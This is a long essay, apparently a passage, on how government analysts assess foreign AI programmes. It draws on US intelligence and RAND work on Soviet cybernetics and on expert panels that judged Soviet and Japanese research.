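# Keeping country specialists to assess foreign AI programmes

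## What country specialists contribute and why they are hard to replace

A country specialist is a professional analyst of one foreign country who reads its laws and newspapers in the original language, knows which of its ministries can give orders to which others, and remembers what its leaders have promised before. Governments have long employed such people to follow armies, harvests and changes of leader, and now want them for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that intend to compete or bargain with a foreign AI programme need a fair picture of it, and so do AI companies with foreign rivals. Most of the recent public evidence about how analysts form that picture comes from American and British work on China.

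Country expertise is working knowledge of one country's language, institutions, politics and sources, and it takes years to build. Thematic expertise, which some writers call functional expertise, is knowledge of a subject, such as AI, chips or weapons, that its holder applies across many countries. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes the difference using a grid with a column for each country and a row for each issue. The country specialist works down a column and sees how one country's politics, economy and army affect each other, while the thematic specialist works along a row. Each specialist misses something. For example, Heuer notes that an analyst can write a detailed and well-informed study of one separatist movement without noticing that similar movements have been gaining strength in Scotland, Quebec and Corsica, and so overlook their common causes. Intelligence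 agencies, including the CIA, employ both kinds of analyst.

An assessment of a foreign programme has to cover both what the programme can do (capability) and what the people who direct it mean to do with it (intention). The work does not divide neatly into capability for engineers and intention for country specialists. Johnston (2005), in *Testing the Intelligence Cycle*, imagines data showing that a country is spending on infrastructure, chemical supplies and research. An economist can tell whether the spending is unusual, but not what the supplies will make. A chemist who recognises the ingredients of a particular agent still cannot tell whether the country has been producing it for years. Neither knows whether the country's leaders want a weapon or something benign.

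Judgements about intention also influence judgements about capability. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, described how this happens. Once the senior regional analysts have decided what an adversary intends, the weapons specialists are likely to give more weight to technical evidence that fits. One CIA weapons analyst acknowledged having assumed, before the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq, that Saddam Hussein's government had the weapons in question. A country specialist's mistake can therefore undermine otherwise careful technical work.

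### What an assessment covers

A full assessment of a national AI programme has at least seven parts, and each of them leaves something for both kinds of expert.

| Part | What a technical specialist can settle alone | What needs knowledge of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How fast a chip runs; how many a known factory could make | Who decides which firms get them; how smuggled chips reach buyers |
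| Energy | How much computing a given power supply can support | Whether a province wants the computing or the cheap power |
| Models | How well a model performs, if outsiders can run it | Which models the state favours; what developers have reason to hide |
| Talent | The quality of published research | Who has real authority in a laboratory; what would make researchers leave |
| Money | What a given sum would buy | Whether the sum is new, and who has to find it |
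| Policy | Whether a target is technically feasible | Whether the document binds anyone |
| Military use | What a system could do if it worked as described | Whether the armed forces have adopted it, and who may order its use |

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its trained parameters, without knowing the developer's language. Such tests are a common starting point for estimating the capability gap, the time by which one country's best models trail another's.

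Assessing China's AI chips takes both technical and country knowledge. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reported in mid-2025 that Huawei's AI chips lagged behind those of the American company Nvidia in performance and production volume, and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. An engineer could establish most of that. RAND also judged that China allocated its AI chips to companies inefficiently, and explaining why requires knowing who allocates the chips and what they gain by it.

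Working out what a data centre's electricity is for takes knowledge of the country as well as engineering. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a national project that encourages new data centres in western China, near large wind and solar farms. Those centres handle storage and analysis that can wait, while work that needs a quick answer stays in the east. A large power connection in the west is therefore weak evidence that millions of people are using a service, and an analyst who knew only the site's power capacity could easily miss this.

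The interpretation of policy depends most on the reader's assumptions. RAND found that Washington sometimes discusses AI as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match human abilities in every area, whereas official discussion in Beijing was less abstract and focused on industry. The Chinese government's goals for 2030 were an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. An analyst who assumes a race to AGI would see money for factory robots as a distraction from the programme, although on RAND's reading it is a large part of the programme's purpose.

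### A ministry announces a computing network

Suppose a ministry announces a national computing network of twenty centres, with 100,000 AI chips in total, all to be running within two years. A technical specialist can say at once what that many chips could train, but not necessarily whether the ministry will have them running as announced.

The country specialist first checks who issued the document. If the ministry acted alone, and ranks no higher than the provinces that must build the centres, the announcement is closer to a request than an order. It would carry more weight if several bodies had signed it, particularly if one was part of the ruling party. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, issued its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* together with the office of the Communist Party's central cyberspace commission.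 The plan set targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so an analyst could compare them with results each year.

The specialist next checks the budget. The money may be in the ministry's own accounts, or the ministry may expect the provinces to find it. It may be new, or it may have appeared in last year's plan under another name. The specialist then reads the tenders, the public invitations to bid for contracts. Twenty tenders for buildings and three for servers suggest that at most three centres will compute anything soon. Award notices name the suppliers, and a supplier subject to export controls may be unable to deliver. If the tenders cover 30,000 chips and the suppliers have installed 12,000, the specialist counts 12,000 as today's capability and the other 88,000 as intention, with varying degrees of doubt.

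Even the 12,000 need a further check, because local officials may have had their own reasons for building. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* counted more than 500 AI data centre projects launched in China in 2023 and 2024, of which a little over 150 were operating, and attributed most of the projects to hype and to local officials' wish for quick, visible results. Some developers never planned to profit from computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, certain companies used the projects to qualify for subsidised power or land, and some sold the electricity back to the grid at a mark-up. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats an estimate from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of the new computing resources stood unused. These three accounts are not fully independent, since all of them draw on one investigation by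 Caiwei Chen of *MIT Technology Review*, and "up to 80%" is an upper limit. But Xi Jinping made the same general complaint when he asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, as quoted in The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

A determined government might requisition the idle chips. The country specialist has to leave it to technical analysts to judge whether machines spread over twenty sites could then work on a single large training run.

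### Mirror-imaging and the German atomic bomb

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign government reasons as one's own would, is hard to notice in oneself. Johnston was an American college student with no training in Chinese studies during the Tiananmen Square protests in the spring of 1989. Johnston expected the two sides to compromise and ruled out a violent end, largely because it would have been unthinkable in the United States. Years later, after hundreds of interviews in and around Beijing, Johnston concluded that many older residents had seen the students as a return of the Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, and had feared disorder more than they disliked the crackdown. People in Beijing may have had reasons to be guarded with a foreign interviewer on this subject. But some of the evidence had existed in Chinese before the protests. In 1987 the academic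 Min Qi asked 1,373 people what democracy meant. One in ten chose elected leaders or limits on power, and a quarter chose guidance by the party centre.

Knowing the country reduces this error but does not eliminate it. Davis argued that even veteran analysts fill gaps in their knowledge with what would make sense to an American-trained rationalist. The CIA's senior political analyst on Iran had followed the country for more than twenty years, spoke Farsi and had visited several times. In August 1978, five months before the shah fell, the analyst wrote that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation.

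The Second World War offers the clearest example of the harm such errors can do. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German work, and reasoned entirely from what good physicists at home were doing. His fear was understandable, since the two countries' knowledge was then much alike. But by the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded from that knowledge that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme.

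Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, used published university lecture lists to form a nearly correct picture of Germany's wartime atomic research. In an American Institute of Physics oral history, Peierls recalls that a German physics journal printed the lists for every German university each semester. They were hard to fake, because local people would have noticed a lecturer who did not exist. The lists showed nearly all the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, whereas a British or American list from the same years would have looked very different. Werner Heisenberg was an exception. He was not lecturing, and a Leipzig student whose topic should have interested him thanked another professor for help. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was up to something, but that Germany had "no crash program". This was open-source intelligence, drawn from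 material that the public can lawfully obtain. Any reader of German could have looked up the lists, but Peierls's inference depended on knowing what an ordinary semester looked like.

British intelligence, which also had a spy inside a German scientific publisher, reached a similar view by the end of 1943. This assessment changed little at first. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and negative and that the project could not treat it as final. In November 1944, an Allied scientific mission working through captured papers and laboratories finally concluded that Germany had no bomb.

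*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this history to China. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites the small risk of igniting the atmosphere that the project accepted at the first test. Fear of a German bomb explains the project's earlier haste better than it explains this risk, since the test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any government AGI project keep the people who track rivals apart from the people who build the systems, because builders gain from an alarming estimate. The wartime record supports this, as Compton's warnings were also appeals for faster work. It also suggests that expertise has limits, since a sound judgement was available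 for most of a year before the Americans would rely on it.

### Rotation and the arithmetic of retention

Peierls had grown up with German universities. An agency that has to develop such knowledge in its own staff needs time, though how much is uncertain. Johnston compares analysts with chess masters, who study and play for more than ten years, and with diagnostic radiologists, who train full time for eight. Neither figure comes from studying intelligence analysts, but eight years is a reasonable working figure.

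Many organisations do not leave people in one place for that long. They rotate staff, moving them after a fixed period to a new post or account (the country or subject an analyst is assigned to follow). Rotation gives future managers a wider view and fills unpopular jobs. Another argument for it is that experienced analysts can become attached to their assumptions. Heuer observed that when a training course invites them to rethink these assumptions, they tend to answer that they have spent 20 years developing them and see no need to change. Yet employers are also paying for those assumptions. In *Combating Mindset*, Davis described analysts as people paid to have a view of what is likely in a given country before they read the day's reports, and thought that such views were usually right.

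The effect of departures is simple to calculate. Let an office recruit H people a year, and let a be the attrition rate, the share of specialists who leave the account each year for any reason. Of one year's recruits, H(1 − a) remain after one year, H(1 − a)² after two, and H(1 − a)^k after k years. Adding up every intake that arrived at least T years ago gives the number of people with at least T years' experience:

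H(1 − a)^T / a

With ten recruits a year and T set at eight, attrition of 10% results in a staff of 100, about 43 of them experienced. Attrition of 20% results in a staff of 50, about eight of them experienced. Doubling the attrition rate therefore halves the staff and cuts the experienced staff by four-fifths. To get back to 43 by recruitment alone, the office would have to recruit about 51 people a year, and most of its staff would be beginners.

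These figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual agency. The formula assumes that recruitment and attrition have long been constant, every recruit arrives with no experience, nobody who leaves returns, and veterans are as likely to leave as newcomers. The last assumption matters most because, at the same average attrition rate, an office that loses people mainly in their first two years will keep more veterans than the formula gives, and one that loses them mainly to retirement will keep fewer. The figures also describe a steady state, which takes years to reach. An office starting from nothing, with 10% attrition, has nobody with eight years' experience until year eight, and gets halfway to its eventual 43 only in about year 14.

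Specialists are hard to replace mainly because their expertise takes time to build. In *Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, Stromecki (2023) found a "dearth" of China expertise and language ability in US intelligence, and warned that building a large pool of specialists would take time even though university and think-tank programmes on China were flourishing. Stromecki recommends using outside experts and machine translation in the meantime. Both help, but interpreting a translated tender still requires knowing why the province issued it.

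Under a fixed three-year rotation, everyone leaves the account at the end of the third year, so only the three latest intakes are ever present. With ten recruits a year and 10% attrition, that makes 10 + 9 + 8.1, or about 27 people, none of whom has eight years on the account. Recruiting more people each year does not help, because it only adds people with less than three years on the account. Analysts can still build up long experience of a country if they rotate within it, say from Chinese industry to the Chinese armed forces and then to Chinese science. An analyst who did that for nine years would have spent all nine on China, without holding any one account for more than three.

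## American assessments of Soviet cybernetics and AI, 1959 to 1974

Analysts can follow one country for years and still misjudge it. In the 1960s a CIA unit and a small team at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California, continuously monitored Soviet computing and AI. Both worked mainly from what Soviet scientists and newspapers published. The CIA unit expected the Soviet Union to run its economy through a national computer network, but the Soviets never built one.

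### What cybernetics covered

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system uses the result of one action to correct the next. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that the word came to cover far more in the Soviet Union. In Stalin's last years the press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. Under Khrushchev scientists revived it and used it to protect subjects that the old orthodoxy had suppressed. Genetics came back as "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics as "economic cybernetics". By 1965, according to the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), the index to a Soviet journal of cybernetics abstracts had more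 than 80 main headings, including queueing theory, mathematical genetics, computer memory and pattern recognition.

Soviet AI research came under cybernetics partly because Soviet cyberneticians treated thinking as a form of information processing. For them, a machine that recognised letters and a machine that ran a steel mill belonged to the same science. There was also an administrative reason. A council on cybernetics at the Academy of Sciences took charge of AI research after 1959, according to the CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964). Soviet officials hoped for machines that could help manage the economy, where people had to make decisions with too little information or more than they could take in.

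### Ford's warnings and the Wiesner panel

In October 1961, as a Communist Party congress opened in Moscow, the Academy's council published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. It included a proposal for a single network of regional computer centres that would collect economic data and control the national economy. The congress adopted a Party programme that promised wide use of computers in planning and management. Gerovitch writes that the CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. John J. Ford led its task force.

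On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the home of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to an audience that included the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He described a programme across the Soviet bloc that aimed to decide the contest with the West, and complained that the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy of its own. On 20 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have entire industries under closed-loop control, in which a computer measures a process and adjusts it automatically. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went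 on neglecting cybernetics.

In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work. Wiesner, who had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Wiener as a mentor, assembled eight experts under the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith. They included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND. Gerovitch lists none of the members as a specialist in Soviet government. The panel met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

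The panel nevertheless reached a clear verdict, according to Herbert Simon, a leading AI researcher who took part in the work. He wrote in his 1991 memoir that the panel had told Wiesner the CIA's document was "a fairy story", and that the opposite answer would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. The finding is more credible because it went against the interest of the panel's own field, but Simon was describing his own side's honesty almost thirty years later. American AI researchers got generous defence funding from 1963 anyway.

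Arrow had reached a similar view before the panel existed. In a letter of 1 November 1962, he compared Soviet mathematical planning to the operations research that American corporations already did, and noted that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the mass of economic data the Soviets were collecting. An economist could see this without knowing how the Soviet ministries were organised. Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964, after leaving office. The only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

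### The 1964 report on AI research

The document that Simon dismissed cannot have been the CIA's report on Soviet AI, which came out in September 1964. The CIA's report was narrower and better supported. Its analysts relied mainly on Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964, many in translations by a government service. The report covered search (trying possible solutions to a problem until one works), pattern recognition, machine learning, planning, induction and the modelling of the brain. It left out conventional computing and the computers that control industrial processes.

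They concluded that Soviet progress in search, pattern recognition and learning compared favourably with American progress. They judged that Soviet AI research as a whole was about as advanced as American research and would probably move at least as fast. They thought significant theoretical achievements highly probable within five years.

Some of the evidence was good enough for a technical reader to check. M. A. Ayzerman, of the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, was teaching a computer to recognise handwritten digits. He treated each image as a point x in a space with one dimension for each measured feature. In outline, every training example xᵢ creates a "potential" K(x, xᵢ) around itself, which falls as the distance from the example grows. For each class c, such as all the fives, the machine adds up the potentials of its examples:

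Φ_c(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ), over all examples xᵢ in class c

It then assigns a new image to the class with the highest total. Ayzerman used ten training examples of each digit. The machine recognised every test image when it had only five digits to tell apart, and 85% of them when it had all ten. An American reader could not check these percentages but could judge the method from the description. The CIA's analysts saw that it was very similar to the method used in an American device for identifying sonar contacts, which was then nearly ready for use.

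The analysts acknowledged the limits of comparing Soviet and American work. AI researchers belonged to rival schools, so an American expert who found no Soviet work in his or her own school would rate the Soviet Union lower, while experts from a rival school would credit Soviet scientists with avoiding a dead end. For many talks on self-organising systems, which adjust their own rules as they run, the analysts had only the titles. In that field they compared the papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with those from a 1959 American conference, found them similar, and judged the Soviet Union to be two to three years behind as of 1961. Research on planning and induction had made little progress in any country.

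The report is weak where it makes claims that no scientific paper could support. The analysts took the unusual freedom with which Soviet scientists discussed thinking machines as proof of how much the regime valued the research. They also judged that Soviet engineers would "probably" be able to build the equipment once the theory had been turned into designs. Evidence for that judgement would have had to come from the computer industry, but the analysts had excluded conventional computing from their study.

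### The 1966 report and the Unified Information Network

Two years later the same CIA office issued a secret survey of cybernetics in the Soviet bloc during 1965. The analysts reported at least four new journals and new institutes in Tashkent, Yerevan, Minsk, Baku, Gorky and Leningrad, which roughly doubled the number of institutes in the Soviet Union. They also recorded that the Yerevan and Baku institutes were reorganised computer centres, so part of the growth was a change of name.

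The count of computer centres has a similar problem. It rose from 240 in December 1964 to 350 in December 1965, but a footnote describes the extra 110 as "built or identified" during the year. Some of them may therefore have been older centres that the CIA had only just identified.

These centres mattered because of the Unified Information Network, a plan to collect, process, store and transmit information for running the whole country. The analysts called it the most significant application of cybernetics discussed in 1965, and thought some of the new centres might join several thousand others in it. They were inconsistent about its progress, placing it at an early stage of research and development in their summary but later listing it among systems "under construction".

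The report also describes a Soviet conference on automatic control that American engineers attended in September 1965, first in Odessa and then for five days aboard a steamship on the Black Sea. They got the impression that most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage, or used computers only to inform human operators. The analysts admired a new computer, the BESM-6, which could perform up to a million operations a second. But they noted that its input and output equipment matched what had been available to Americans for six years, and that it would take some years to turn the design into widely available machines. They blamed weak production technology in industry, not a lack of scientific skill. Confidence in what Soviet engineers could build had fallen considerably since 1964.

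### What the Soviet Union had built

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963, was responsible for designing a computerised system to manage the economy. The table compares American claims with what existed. The right-hand column is based on Gerovitch, except for the first row, which is based on the CIA's account of the 1965 conference.

| Date of claim | American claim | What existed |
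|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Schlesinger: by 1970 computers might control whole industries in closed loops | In 1965, mostly plans and aids for human operators |
| 1964 | CIA: architects are drawing up plans for a central facility in Moscow, on a site already chosen | The institute had a few rooms and no computer; its own building was ready only in the mid-1970s |
| January 1965 | CIA: computer centres will have regional links by 1967 | In 1967 the institute received its first computer and installed it in a local school |
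| October 1966 | CIA: 350 centres might become nodes of the network | Centres rarely had more than one machine, and no network connected them |

The institute's first computer, a Ural-14B, was slow and unreliable and had little memory. To run a few experiments, the staff had to connect it to a BESM-6 at their Leningrad branch, which created the institute's first network. The Ministry of Defence was building its own network, and in the mid-1960s the economists asked the ministry to open it to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any.

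Besides problems with money, computerised planning threatened the officials who made economic decisions by hand. In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) follows several of the network proposals of the 1960s and 1970s and describes how these officials slowed the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. The institute gave up the national system and turned to mathematical models.

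Gerovitch argues that CIA analysts apparently confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. The documents support this criticism of the early warnings. The task force wrote that Soviet policy makers had taken up cybernetic methods on an unprecedented scale when the network was still a proposal in a book.

The charge oversimplifies the CIA's 1966 report. The Party programme of 1961 was official policy, at least on paper. The analysts also knew that V. D. Lebedev, a deputy head of the national economic council, had announced in March 1965 that 119 factories would install computers within two years. They cited a March 1966 *Izvestia* item on the adoption of a decree on a state network of computing centres. They were right to report that the government had endorsed the idea, but wrong to suppose that the endorsement came with money and with power over the ministries.

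The CIA deserves some allowance for hindsight here, because Gerovitch took the Defence Ministry's reply from a memoir that Nikolai Fedorenko published in 1999. In 1966 the CIA knew of Fedorenko as the editor of one of the four new journals. A journal reached Washington by post, but a visitor or an informant would have had to report that Moscow's economists had no computer in their offices.

### RAND's translations

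RAND's work on Soviet cybernetics grew out of an American delegation's tour of the Soviet Union in 1959. Willis Ware published a five-paragraph description of the trip. According to computer-museum.ru, the visit eventually led to RAND's journal *Soviet Cybernetics Review*.

Ware and his colleague Wade Holland began with individual machines. In *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, Ware and Holland (1963) published translated articles on eight Soviet-bloc computers with their own comments, and noted that an article on the BESM-II contradicted other sources. In *Soviet Cybernetics Technology—III*, Ware, Holland and Kozak (1963) set out the instruction formats of five Soviet computers (the form in which a programmer had to write each command), with charts giving the Russian terms beside the English. Holland then compiled a *Russian-English dictionary of cybernetics and computer technology* (1966),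 and early in 1967 he started a bulletin of translated news, which became the *Review*. The first issues appeared in a RAND series for work that staff usually did in their own time. According to Ware (2008), in *RAND and the Information Evolution*, RAND's catalogue contains about 80 issues and related documents.

The *Review* published a lot of bad news about Soviet computing, much of it from Soviet officials and engineers. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 6*, featured a leading Soviet expert who told a programming conference about a five-year gap in programming, poor hardware design and repetitive research. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 1*, reported that computers still running on vacuum tubes were overheating. Holland (1971), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 2*, reported that one Soviet ministry had found only 27% of the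 engineers and 40% of the applied mathematicians it was looking for.

RAND also followed the Ryad project, in which the Soviet Union and its allies tried to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. The official history dated the decision to December 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a very senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked it to the RAND team about ten years before the article, at least five years ahead of the official date. IBM had announced the System/360 only in April 1964, so the official may have passed on an intention rather than a settled decision. Even so, RAND could not have learned this from journals so early. In 1971 and 1972 the project's managers repeatedly announced that the machines were about to arrive, which annoyed their East European partners. When the machines were finally shown in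 May 1973, very little of the equipment was working.

It would be unfair to judge CIA reports of 1964 and 1966 by what RAND learned in the 1970s, because in 1964 RAND was not noticeably more sceptical than the CIA. Levien and Maron (1964) wrote their survey, *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union*, for officials and the military, among others, because cybernetics had become a subject of "intense interest" in the USSR. The CIA started from the same observation.

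The closest comparison is between the CIA's October 1966 report and RAND's June 1967 bulletin on the Soviet press. The CIA's analysts considered the new Ural computers, which were compatible with one another, suitable for networks. Holland (1967), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, reported that Soviet magnetic tapes were not interchangeable and held information for no more than a month. Centres using such tapes would have struggled to share records even by post. The same issue described a new management information system in Kiev, and in 1971 RAND reported that some 30 automated management systems for entire industries or sectors were on the way. RAND passed on Soviet promises much as the CIA did, but its readers also learned about the tapes and could judge the promises for themselves.

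The contrast probably owes more to the form of the work. Someone who translates an article about a computer has to describe the computer accurately and can mark a contradiction in a note, without having to say whether the Soviet Union is winning. Different customers do not explain the contrast, because the US Air Force paid for at least some of the research, including a volume of RAND's *Soviet cybernetics technology* (1968), and also had its own alarmists. In 1967 the commander of its Foreign Technology Division warned that a computerised command centre in Moscow might one day impose its system on Americans.

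RAND stopped publishing the *Review* in mid-1974, about a year after the Ryad computers went on show. By then Holland had worked on the subject for at least eleven years. According to Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Soviet attempts to build a national network continued until 1989, and all failed.

### Missing knowledge and a thesis to defend

Some of the CIA's errors came from not knowing how the Soviet state worked. In 1964 its analysts expected decision-making machines to be especially useful to "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". A specialist in Soviet economic administration might have expected each ministry to defend its own powers and budget, as the ministries did. The analysts also treated every institute, journal and conference with "cybernetics" in its title as part of one growing programme, though many of the scientists involved were geneticists, economists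 or linguists who used the word as a safe name for their own subject.

The CIA's analysts knew that physiologists had used cybernetics to escape from the official doctrine of Pavlov. A 1958 Soviet article praised cybernetics under socialism and condemned it under capitalism, and in 1966 the analysts interpreted it as a disguised plea for quantitative sociology. They could also follow a decision through the bureaucracy when they tried. They traced a recommendation on teaching machines from a group of psychologists through two councils to a minister, who issued a directive. They gave no such account of the network, although they thought it had perhaps the highest priority in the long-range programme.

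That omission is harder to explain by ignorance. Ford's branch existed to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics, and Ford both described Soviet work and argued for an American response. The panel's 1963 verdict did not change the unit's direction. At a public conference in November 1964, Ford predicted a new kind of international competition over information techniques in government. The summary of the 1966 report described a "marked acceleration" of Soviet efforts, while the American engineers' doubts about computer control appeared only in the body of the text. Most of the cautions quoted here come from the analysts themselves, so they did not hide contrary evidence. They seem to have treated it as a reason to expect the network to arrive later.

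Belief in an all-powerful Soviet centre and a unit's stake in the threat would both produce overestimates, so their effects are difficult to separate. A specialist on the Soviet Union would probably have corrected the belief, but correcting the unit would have required an outsider with the authority to ask for its evidence again in 1964 and 1966, as Wiesner's panel had done in 1963. By then Americans were travelling to Soviet conferences and factories, and one of them could have visited the Moscow institute and asked to see its computer.

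## Panels of working scientists sent to judge Soviet and Japanese research

The main alternative to employing permanent specialists is to borrow an active scientist for a single assessment. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher who taught at Berkeley and advised RAND, went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 as an official delegate to a congress on automatic control, then travelled on to Tbilisi, Yerevan, Kiev, Leningrad and Riga. His report shows what a visiting scientist can find out in a few weeks.

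### A delegate in six Soviet cities

Gaining access was often the hardest part. Feigenbaum's *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960* describes official tours for groups of about 60 people, with no opportunity for detailed questions. Soviet delegates stayed in separate hotels and mostly did not wear their name badges. The institute that controlled the design of new computers in Moscow turned away even foreigners who carried written invitations from its director. In Tbilisi and Riga, by contrast, one telephone call was enough to arrange a meeting.

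Once inside, Feigenbaum could ask questions that a layman could not. Staff at the computing centre in Tbilisi told him they had developed an automatic programming system, which would spare people from writing in machine code. When he asked to write a program in it, they wanted him to use machine code instead, and he learned that the system existed only on paper. In Kiev, supposedly a centre of "economic cybernetics", the director of the computing centre told him that nobody there was working on it. His visit came the year before the Party congress that promised wide use of computers in planning.

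His best find was in Riga, where E. I. Arin had written a program in 1955 and 1956 that learned to solve simple equations, such as ax + bx + c = dx + ex + f. It stored each equation as a list of six coefficients and began with an easy case in which all but one were zero. It then applied rules of algebra at random, such as adding a and b or multiplying everything by a constant. A rule that turned a coefficient into 0 or 1 became more likely to be chosen next time. When a sequence of rules produced a solution, the program tried the same sequence on five more equations with different numbers. If the sequence worked, the program stored it, added another coefficient and looked for steps that would turn the harder problem into one it could already solve. Working out a method for one type of equation took about 40 minutes on a computer that performed 2,000 operations a second.

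Feigenbaum recognised in Arin's work many of the ideas of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, whose early problem-solving programs dated from about the same time. He thought Arin might have reached their full theory independently with a better computer. A Russian-speaking analyst without training in AI would probably have missed this. But Feigenbaum was measuring Arin against his own school, a bias that CIA analysts would describe in 1964.

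Feigenbaum concluded that Soviet computer science was behind, but that the gap was "neither large nor based on a lack of understanding of fundamental principles". He thought the United States definitely led in designing and producing computers, but had no doubt that the Soviet Union would fairly soon be producing as many. In a 1961 postscript, he cited new projects as signs that computer time was becoming less scarce. One was a chess program that the world champion Mikhail Botvinnik was helping to write.

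His judgement of Soviet ideas held up much better than his forecast, since Soviet scientists were still short of good computers a quarter of a century later. Like the CIA's analysts, he also thought that efficient central planning by computer might be feasible in the relatively near future. He had seen evidence against this in Tbilisi, where two teams were working on machine translation within a few blocks of each other. A specialist in Soviet administration might have known whether Moscow had intended this or a confused bureaucracy had let it happen, but he could not tell.

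### Borrowed experts on Soviet science

By the 1980s the American government regularly brought in outside scientists to assess foreign research. The Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC), run by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), recruited a new panel for each subject. FASAC's *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change* sets out the rule that reviewers should be American scientists who were expert and still active in the field.

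*Soviet Space Science Research* (Lanzerotti, Henry and colleagues, 1986) was the work of a typical panel. Its eight members each came from a different employer, including Bell Laboratories, Cornell University and NASA. They already knew Soviet research from journals and from Soviet and other foreign colleagues, and for the assessment they read much more of the open literature, including news releases. They found excellent Soviet theory in astronomy and astrophysics but few discoveries from observation. Such a panel needed neither access to secrets nor an official tour, but it could assess only what Soviet scientists had published or told their colleagues.

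FASAC based its review of the information sciences on several of its earlier assessments, the judgement of some of the scientists who wrote them, and other public sources. The review covered the state of Soviet computing and its effects on other sciences, and estimated how the political reforms then under way would affect future research. FASAC had chosen its scientists for their technical knowledge, which was less useful for judging the effects of the reforms.

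For FASAC's *Climate research in the former Soviet Union* (1993), a panel of six experts examined work from 1985 to 1992. They judged the best of it as good as the best in the West, especially in theory and data analysis, but thought an apparent lack of modern computers had severely hampered the research. They doubted that the computer gap would close in the foreseeable future, given the state of the economy.

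Interviewing scientists was a cheaper way to use their expertise than convening panels. The CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985) drew on interviews with nearly 100 active American scientists who had visited Soviet colleagues, met them at conferences or followed their publications. The interviewers compared common themes with other studies and with information from Soviet scientists. Like the FASAC panels, the study found that Soviet science was strong in theory and weak in computing. Between them, the American scientists had also noticed much of what a country specialist would look for, including how institutions worked. An institute's director could decide which projects went ahead and who travelled abroad, and one director had suppressed work on plate tectonics. Laboratories avoided large joint projects because nobody knew who would get the credit.

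Their forecast was less successful. The study predicted gradual change over two decades and said the existing research problems would probably last another ten years, but the Soviet Union broke up six years later.

### How the Japanese panels worked

George Gamota, a physicist who oversaw research at the US Defense Department, found that the government knew a lot about foreign weapons but not enough about foreign technology in general. He writes in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context* that when a president came home from a foreign visit with an agreement to cooperate on technology, the White House science office would ask every agency what it knew about the country. Officials answered in a hurry, often from memory, and then forgot about the problem until the next time.

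In late 1982 Gamota persuaded the Commerce Department to start a programme to assess Japanese technology, known first as JTECH and later as the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC). By the time the department had dealt with procurement and consulted other agencies, nearly half of the officials who had backed the idea were gone. SAIC prepared the first studies in 1984 and 1985, which appeared together as *Japanese technology assessment* (Albus, 1986). Loyola College in Baltimore later took over coordination. A report by JTEC (1992) lists just seven staff, who also served a sister programme.

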